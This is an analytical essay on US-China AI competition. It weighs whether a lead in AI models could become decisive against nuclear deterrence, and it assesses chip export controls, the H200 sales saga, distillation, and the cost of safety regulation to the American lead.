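If the United States and China want different things from AI, the gap between their best models is a poor measure of who is winning. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are pursuing "other axes of progress", partly because they lack resources and partly because of government priorities. Huxiu found China strong in short videos, Chinese-language documents and small models that run on an ordinary graphics card. China also has many capable developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China, so the failure of any one Chinese company would matter less.

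In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a historical reason to care about how widely a country uses AI. He argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity across the economy but take decades to do so. In his account, the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most, and to do this it needs a broad supply of trained engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. Many other accounts of rising powers assume that a country pulls ahead by dominating a new industry first.

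Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan was so strong in consumer electronics and memory chips that many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that Japan fell short because the United States spread computers more widely through its economy. He has described China as worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so his argument does not automatically favour China.

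Anthropic replies that AI will spread faster than electricity did. It expects that a government could start using a new model's military abilities within weeks, and that better models will speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, turning a lead in models into a lead in other technologies. Parrack adds that a country with more compute can run more AI workers throughout its economy. Unlike electricity, AI might itself supply much of the skilled workforce that Ding considers essential, which would make his historical examples a weaker guide.

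The disagreement depends on how much the newest model can do that a slightly older one cannot. If a nine-month-old model is good enough to run a warehouse, China loses little in warehousing by being nine months behind. The lag matters more in hacking, but even there rivals may soon have similar capabilities. Within seven months of Claude Mythos Preview's release to partners, Epoch's researchers had used GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 had an easier task because it worked from published fixes that had not yet reached users, but anyone can download the model.

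## Could a lead in AI become decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as having technology and other assets sufficient for "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) opens with this definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a newer one by the researcher Coates, which also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely.

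Being much stronger than everyone else may not be decisive. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating a country may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

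To become decisive, a lead in AI must first grow, or at least last. It must then turn into military or economic power, and that power must overcome retaliation, which could be nuclear if it comes from the strongest rivals. If each of these three steps has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the lead has a one in eight chance of becoming decisive.

### Would the lead grow?

A follower usually has the easier job, because copying a discovery takes less work than making it. The main reason to expect a lead in AI to grow instead is recursive self-improvement. Once a company's models can do the work of its researchers, the company can run many copies at once, each working faster than a person, and each new model is a better researcher than the last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Amadori and colleagues, argued that a lead of "mere months" could then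 be decisive, because in that time the leader might go from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it.

The unusually fast rise in American models' test scores between June and November 2026 could be the start of such a cycle, but it could also be explained by more compute, better data or a good run of releases. The evidence would be stronger if progress kept accelerating from one generation of models to the next while spending on chips grew no faster than before. Mateusz adds that the conditions for self-improvement and its limits are still uncertain.

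A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when a lead would grow. Let G be the gap between leader and follower in the natural logarithm of capability, so that equal steps represent equal multiplications. The gap changes over time as follows:

dG/dt = (leader's own growth rate − follower's own growth rate) − k·G

Here k is the speed of copying. A larger gap leaves the follower more to copy, which helps it catch up faster. The gap stops changing when copying narrows it as fast as the leader's faster growth widens it. At that point, the gap equals the difference in growth rates divided by k.

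Suppose the leader's capability grows at a rate of 2.0 a year, the follower's own research adds 1.5 a year, and k is 1. The gap settles at 0.5, where copying supplies the other 0.5 a year that the follower needs to keep pace. The leader gains 0.5 in three months, so the follower stays three months behind indefinitely, even though its own research adds less each year.

| Assumption | Leader's rate | Follower's rate | k | Gap settles at | Leader's capability compared with follower's | Follower's delay |
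|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 3 months |
| Copying becomes harder | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 7 times | 12 months |
| AI doubles both rates | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 times | 3 months |
| AI doubles only the leader's rate | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 12 times | 7.5 months |
| Copying stops | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | Never settles | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

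Making copying harder widens the gap slowly. If k fell from 1 to 0.25, the follower would be only about five months behind after a year, and the gap would take almost three years to move halfway from its old level to its new one.

When AI doubles both rates, the follower is still three months behind, but those three months now amount to a larger gap in capability. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares a similar effect in economic growth to the Tour de France, where the same gap in time becomes a longer gap on the road when the riders go downhill, even if everyone pedals equally hard. If the leader's rate doubled every year while the follower's own rate stayed at 1.5, the delay would level off at about nine months, but the gap in capability would keep growing. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right about a lead of mere months even if Chinese companies never fall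 years behind.

Much depends on k, which published research, open-weight models, distillation and theft all raise. A company can lower it by keeping its best models to itself, but then it loses the revenue from selling them. Dan Wang's 2025 letter, quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, implies that k is high. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on it any better than it kept one on the atomic bomb. He makes an exception for an advantage that is immediately decisive.

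### Would it turn into power?

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* assesses any proposed route to world domination by asking what materials it needs, how long someone would have to control the AI, and what others could do to stop it. Cyberattacks are the quickest route by these tests, since they need only computers.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. They class it as a means to "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. However, defenders would also have AI and could use it to find and repair flaws. Whether AI will help attackers or defenders more is still unclear. Even a successful attack might not force a government to surrender, since it could lose its power grid and still refuse.

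Better weapons could do more, but they take longer to develop. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would speed up all military research, and that a country that alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Defenders may be slow to respond. The United States began building its first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). OpenAI considers what would happen if, by 2030, AI were making undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of the 12 planned submarines first went to sea, undersea sensing would be 50 years more advanced than planners had expected it to be when the class retired.

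The attacker faces delays as well. It cannot use a design for an underwater sensor to find submarines until it has built many of the sensors and placed them in the sea, and rivals can see that happening and respond. Better software for analysing existing satellite images would be much faster to deploy and harder to notice.

The third route is economic, and a country could take it without attacking anyone. For most of recent history, output has grown roughly exponentially, so countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought, a research group, expects this to change if AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then invest its output in more machine labour, which would produce more output and still more labour. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. In Forethought's simplest version, which leaves out trade and copying, output at time t is:

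Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − c·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is the country's output at the start and c is a constant. A country that starts twice as large as another grows twice as fast. By the time its output becomes infinite in the model, the smaller country's output has only doubled. No real economy can grow infinitely large, but the example shows how a lead in size could become overwhelming.

Forethought then considers four objections:

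- **Trade.** Countries that trade grow together, so the largest trading bloc would win. The United States has about 25% of world output, and the other 75% could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To outgrow everyone else, a country would need more than half of world output. That is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.
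- **Self-sufficiency.** No country can make advanced chips alone. Suddenly cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third, but a leader whose economy was doubling every year could recover quickly, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.
- **Copying.** Followers can adopt inventions without repeating the work behind them, which is how Japan and China once grew faster than the United States.
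- **Precedent.** If 51 of 100 equal partners joined forces to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology or a strong national government might prevent such a split.

Forethought finds the third objection fairly convincing. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. American systems might show German workers how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer for a time. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The United States and its allies are the most likely to try this, by extending their chip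 controls against authoritarian countries. A single company is less likely to succeed, though Forethought still finds it "strikingly plausible" that one could.

A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, reposted on the forum LessWrong, challenges the objection about copying. Leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace, so a country whose AI was improving fast enough could pull away before others copied it. In the gap model, the leader's growth rate would rise while k stayed the same.

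Less dramatic forecasts give less reason to expect one country to outgrow the rest. Economists surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress. In a RAND growth model covering 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If one country alone gained that much every year for 20 years, it would roughly double in size relative to the others. A White House paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), compares AI's possible effects to the Industrial Revolution, when industrial nations pulled ahead of the rest. A doubling in relative size would seriously change the balance of power, but rivals would notice it happening over those 20 years.

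### Could it overcome nuclear retaliation?

A nuclear-armed country that falls behind economically still has its weapons. It is protected by a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained their argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They think that between nuclear powers, wealth and weapons matter less than who is willing to run the greater risk. The United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, but they have little success in coercing it.

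To remove the protection a rival gets from its nuclear weapons, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of them before launch, cut the rival's leaders off from them or shoot down the missiles in flight.

Submarines are the hardest to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Defenders could respond with jamming or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. The attacker has to find every submarine, because a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. During parts of the Cold War, the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow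 waters, but it was never good enough to be sure of destroying them all.

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding them because it can search far more satellite images than human analysts can, and narrowing down a missile's location reduces the number of warheads needed to cover the area. But a defender can counter this cheaply with netting over roads, dummy vehicles and faster driving, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) noted that an attacker must track all of a country's mobile weapons, and that finding only some of them is of limited use.

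Destroying every launcher would require near-perfect reliability against each one. If a country had 100 hidden launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37%. Even at 99.9% each, there would be almost a one in ten chance that at least one survived. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation against the real targets.

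Missile defence could stop a few surviving missiles, but at great expense. The missiles travel at 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within about 30 minutes, possibly among decoys much cheaper than the interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled in beforehand.

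Lalwani says many parts of nuclear command systems are already vulnerable to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI in an adversary's hands could create new threats to these systems, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to disrupt them. Blocking orders for even an hour might give the attacker time to find more of the defender's weapons. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically.

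Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome all this. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts a "decisive economic and military advantage" that would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious, but they take seriously the possibility of a "strategic monopoly" that would upend the nuclear balance. They suggest that AI might make the ocean transparent, locate every mobile launcher or produce a missile defence that works. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead in AI could weaken the deterrent that has restrained great powers since the late 1950s.

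Patell and Guest report that Coates considers a decisive advantage unlikely, even for a country that alone possesses powerful AI, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. The RAND scholar Edward Geist thinks AI may strengthen deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could be a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an attacker than at giving one a clear view. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but list the machine among the weapons that might undermine deterrence. Both could be right, because deception can hide a defender's launchers as well as an attacker's preparations.

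Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If it improves gradually, defenders can build more decoys and move their launchers more often, and the sceptics have the better case. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast improvement could create dangerous periods when the leader has new abilities and its rivals have not yet adapted. But the leader's own armed forces would also need time to test and trust a new system. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

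The answer also depends on how much retaliation a leader would accept. Many academics think that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is pointless if the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", because it sees losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* likewise requires only that an attacker destroy almost all the weapons and avoid unacceptable damage. Under this looser standard, even imperfect AI could tempt a reckless leader to strike. But a state that expects to lose two cities whenever it uses its advantage can hardly impose its will on every rival indefinitely.

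On present evidence, a decisive advantage over nuclear powers is unlikely without a very fast and well-hidden improvement in AI. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally have less protection. Subnuclear dominance could be decisive against them, so they have reason to fear hegemony even if the United States and China can still deter each other. Even a lead that never became decisive could cause a war, if a rival believed it would soon become decisive and attacked first.

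### How the best objective depends on the kind of world

Governments have to choose a policy before they know how powerful AI will become. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a former developer of AI systems for the US government, propose a way to do this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning limited and much better at some tasks than others. They also ask whether catching up will be easy or hard, and whether China is racing to build the best models or concentrating on using and copying existing ones. The possible combinations of answers to these three questions describe eight worlds.

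Sullivan and Feldman want American leadership in all eight worlds, but their advice differs greatly between them. The last column of the table, which is inferred from their scenarios, shows which objective fits each world best.

| World | AI's ceiling | Catching up | Is China racing? | Their advice to the United States | Objective that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten controls to the limit; work with China against loss of control | Dominance, at very high risk |
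| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Protect the lead, slow down for safety and earn other countries' trust | Dominance for the United States; preventing hegemony for others |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Race defensively; strengthen defences; cooperate to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states | Parity |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build defences and safeguards | A temporary lead, then parity |
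| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Yes | Fund research steadily; spread AI through industry, the armed forces and foreign markets | A lead, though parity is tolerable |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity | A lead, with checks on its use |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad; consider open models | Parity, with a choice of suppliers |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | No | Compete on deployment, as with 5G mobile networks | Preventing hegemony |

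The case for dominance is strongest in worlds 1 and 2, where a lead matters most and lasts longest. In world 1, however, Sullivan and Feldman warn that faster progress would make accidents and unintended escalation more likely. They see a case there for an agreement between the United States and China to limit development while safety work catches up, though they expect it to be fragile. In world 3, others soon catch up with the leader, so good defences matter more than a few extra months of lead.

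A policy can also change the world it was meant for. Tighter export controls may make catching up harder. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would probably start racing overnight, turning world 2 into world 1. An American crash programme might have the same effect much earlier.

Late 2026 does not fit any one world. Chinese companies have usually followed American ones within months, which suggests catching up is fairly easy, but the gap widened in the autumn. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it and check how much harm the policy would do if they were wrong. They also want intelligence agencies to watch for signs of a shift from one world to another, such as a change in how quickly rivals reproduce a new ability. If the evidence changes,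 a government would find it much easier to lift an export control than to persuade a rival to call off a race.

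## Which policies follow from seeking dominance, and do they work?

A government that wants a longer lead can slow its rival down or speed up its own country's progress. The United States is trying to do both. It limits China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and American models. It also promotes American AI abroad, helps companies build data centres at home and regulates them lightly. Some of these policies undercut others, and supporters of dominance disagree about the chip limits.

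### Deny China chips, or sell them?

One camp would deny China advanced chips because it cannot make enough of its own. Scott Alexander makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, using projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026:

| US policy and enforcement | New American compute compared with new Chinese compute |
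|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31 to 1 |
| No sales, smuggling at its usual rate | 10 to 1 |
| Sales of advanced chips allowed | About 2 to 1 |

Another of the institute's scenarios assumes aggressive exports, and in it China comes out ahead. Alexander adds that every chip sold to China is one an American company cannot use, which is true as long as chips are scarce.

The other camp would sell chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, switching becomes expensive, Huawei loses customers and Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of sales. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*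 (2026).

Alexander doubts that sales would keep China dependent, because its government could buy American chips and keep developing its own. Anthropic points out that China began its largest programmes to build a chip industry years before the US controls, so the controls did not create that ambition. Some also argue that a modest American lead would keep China from panicking and trying even harder to catch up. Alexander finds it odd to keep a lead small now so that it can be bigger later. The argument makes more sense for someone who wants parity.

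### What happened to the H20 and the H200

The US government has changed its policy on both chips. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

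The much more powerful H200 had a similar history. Trump agreed to sales in December 2025, and officials began reviewing applications one by one in January. Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan shipped the chips to the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff before they went on to China. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

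Few H200 chips reached China at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster, so American reluctance is a poor explanation.

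China let in the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

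This is awkward for people who favour sales, because China can only become dependent on chips it is willing to buy. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that China would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Supporters of sales could reply that China learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on the United States, and that an open market might have worked without those restrictions. The episode is weaker evidence about denial, since the Chinese government was itself responsible for much of it.

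### Smuggling and rented chips

A ban on sales does not keep all American chips from Chinese companies. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is about 50 times the annual budget for chip controls, by Alexander's figures, at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls.

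Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them and, until recently, often legal. US law covered the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not import. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way.

The government moved to close this gap with a new rule in November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November and gives existing data centres with such customers 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also require licences,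 because the government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt from this second requirement.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or a linked group, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites. Whether those amounts matter depends on what Chinese companies need the compute for.

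### Is compute still what matters most?

In its May paper, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing AI. The company says that most capability gains have historically come from using more compute, and that talent, data and better algorithms are irrelevant without enough of it. In December, however, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

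Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. The exceptions may well include the largest Claude models, as a commenter on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, noted.

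Both statements can be true because a company uses compute for more than the final training run. A common way to describe progress is:

effective compute = compute used in training × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find ways to get the same result from less computing. Suppose that in one year a company doubles the compute in its training runs and its algorithms become eight times as efficient. Its effective compute grows 16-fold, which is four doublings, three of them from algorithms. But finding those improvements may have taken thousands of experiments, mostly failures, that together used far more compute than the final run. So a rival with a seventh of the compute can test fewer ideas. Kaplan says companies need large amounts of compute for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and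 learns from its scores.

The two texts still differ about the past. Anthropic's claim that most gains came from more compute covers more than a decade, while Kaplan's covers the past few years, so both can be true only if the balance has recently changed.

Limiting a company's chips lengthens its training runs, and a rough calculation shows by how much. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and companies typically achieve perhaps 40% of that in training. With the 10,000 H200s that AsiaOne says several Chinese companies have obtained, a run of 10^26 operations would take nearly ten months. With 100,000, it would take one month. With the roughly 760 that a company can rent at one site under the new rule, it would take more than ten years.

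Chip controls therefore cannot reliably stop a large Chinese company from training one model as big as most of this year's Claude models. But they can limit how many experiments it runs, how much reinforcement learning it does and how many customers it serves. For these purposes, the total supply of chips matters more than the size of the largest cluster. Experiments are also easy to divide among small sites, so the gap in the November rule is more useful to Chinese companies than it first appears.

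Better algorithms also spread through departing employees, published papers and hackers, while data centres can't be copied that way. If algorithms now produce most of the progress, the spread of American discoveries could undo part of the benefit of denying China chips. That strengthens the case for guarding research secrets as well as chips.

The case for chip controls would strengthen again if AI took over more AI research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even without larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI systems doing research need chips to run on, so the American lead in compute would matter more.

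### Chipmaking equipment and the allies who sell it

Export limits on chipmaking equipment work more slowly than limits on chips but may matter more in the long run. A chip gives China a fixed amount of compute for a few years, while a machine that makes chips can keep adding to the supply. Someone could therefore support selling China the H200 and oppose selling it the machines without contradiction.

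The most important chipmaking machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot buy them. Chinese factories still use older deep ultraviolet machines, and Anthropic wants to restrict these too, along with repairs and spare parts. Anthropic argues that China also cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei's small output is good evidence that the limits hurt Chinese chipmaking, although any newcomer would find advanced chips hard to make. Alexander says China itself expects to need about ten years to catch up.

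The controls depend on allies because American companies do not make all the equipment. A bill in the US Senate would compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Companies in those countries would give up Chinese customers to protect a lead held mainly by American companies.

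The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Allies and chip companies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. But the new restrictions on remote access also apply to foreign companies' products that contain covered American chips, however small a share of the product the chips make up, so allies may soon have similar complaints.

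### How China can retaliate

China's best-known means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need licences, and that it would give special scrutiny to those used for advanced chips. Weeks later, as part of a trade truce, China suspended these rules for a year and the United States suspended a rule extending its own restrictions to many Chinese companies' subsidiaries.

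The truce seems to have weakened American enforcement as well. In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Huang had resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. BIS (2026), part of the Commerce Department, said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule on remote access.

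China is also preparing to control exports of its own AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed limits on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign data centre, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

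The draft would do little harm to the United States today, because American companies do not depend on Chinese models the way Chinese companies depend on American chips. It would matter more if China pulled ahead in some area, such as AI for robots. For now it could help American exporters, since foreign customers who want to run a Chinese model on their own computers might have to wait for a licence.

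### Stopping distillation

Better chip controls would do less good if Chinese companies could copy American models cheaply. According to Anthropic, these companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. This saves them much of the work of collecting data and discovering what good answers look like.

Anthropic's evidence that distillation matters comes mostly from people in China. A former ByteDance researcher called it a shortcut that lets companies avoid building their own data pipelines, and an article in a state-owned outlet called it a "back door" that Chinese labs depend on. These statements show that distillation is common, but not how many months it saves.

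The White House has published a memo on the copying of AI models by training on their answers, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against the practice. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that it is illegal and to help American companies share information about attackers. A law would have limited force against a company in Beijing, so stopping the copying depends largely on detecting it. That is difficult because every customer receives the model's answers, and a customer who plans to train on them can look like any other. A developer that demands proof of identity or withholds its best model will lose honest customers too. Tighter chip controls would help a little, since a company still needs compute to train on the answers it has collected.

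### Selling the American stack and building at home

The Trump administration also wants to widen the lead by selling more AI to other countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support export packages that cover the whole AI stack, with government help on financing. A country that has bought such a package has less reason to buy from Huawei. Anthropic supports the policy for this reason and says that American infrastructure built now would deny Chinese companies the footholds they need later.

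But the government is also restricting sales to some of the same countries. Singapore and Malaysia are large markets for chips as well as suspected routes to China. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News, although Nvidia expects demand elsewhere to make up for it. Data centres that lose access to American chips may turn to rival suppliers. The exemption for American companies eases this conflict but encourages those countries to rent from American cloud companies instead of owning equipment, which some of them will resist.

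In the United States, electricity limits data centres more than money does. A data centre cannot use its chips until it has power, and Anthropic lists cheap, abundant energy among China's strengths. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and offer them federal land. This could bring compute into use sooner, but the government probably deserves little credit for the American lead in compute, since companies had strong reasons to build anyway. Subsidies do not increase that lead if they go to projects that would have been built without them.

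### Would safety rules cost America the lead?

Supporters of light regulation say the United States cannot risk holding its companies back. Alexander tested this claim by estimating the cost of bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

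METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, had annual budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would be at most 0.1% of that. People at AI companies suggested allowing 1% instead, mainly to cover complexity, staff and delay. He added perhaps another 1% for the demands he expected next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If these demands took 2% in total, and the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

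Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 2% cost would shorten the lead by three to six days, and a 10% cost would shorten it by two to four weeks. The loss would reach five to ten months only if ten rules each added 10%, and Alexander agrees that costs that large could change the outcome of a close race.

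Kaplan's disclosure makes the estimate less certain. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on an H200, which would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million at $2 to $3 an hour. Tests costing $25 million would be 12% to 18% of the cost of the final run, instead of 0.1%. Their share of the full development cost is lower, because that cost includes more than the final run, but it could easily be above Alexander's figure. But both state laws use 10^26 operations as their threshold for a frontier model, so a developer could build many leading models without reaching it. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25.

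The better argument against safety rules is that a rule delaying every model by a month takes a month off the lead, even if complying costs little. On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would postpone training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A law that imposed a similar delay on every American developer could use up about a sixth of a lead of eight or nine months. Opponents also worry that modest rules will lead to stricter ones. But the bills Alexander examined mostly require tests and disclosure, and a company can do much of that while it continues its research.

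The case for lighter regulation is stronger for organisations that use AI than for those that develop it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess each year whether their AI systems discriminated, and to notify everyone affected by a decision. Alexander thinks such duties could discourage small organisations from using AI at all, and that an advantage in chips might not make up for this. China hopes to win by using AI widely, so slow adoption could set the United States back more than safety tests for a few large developers would.

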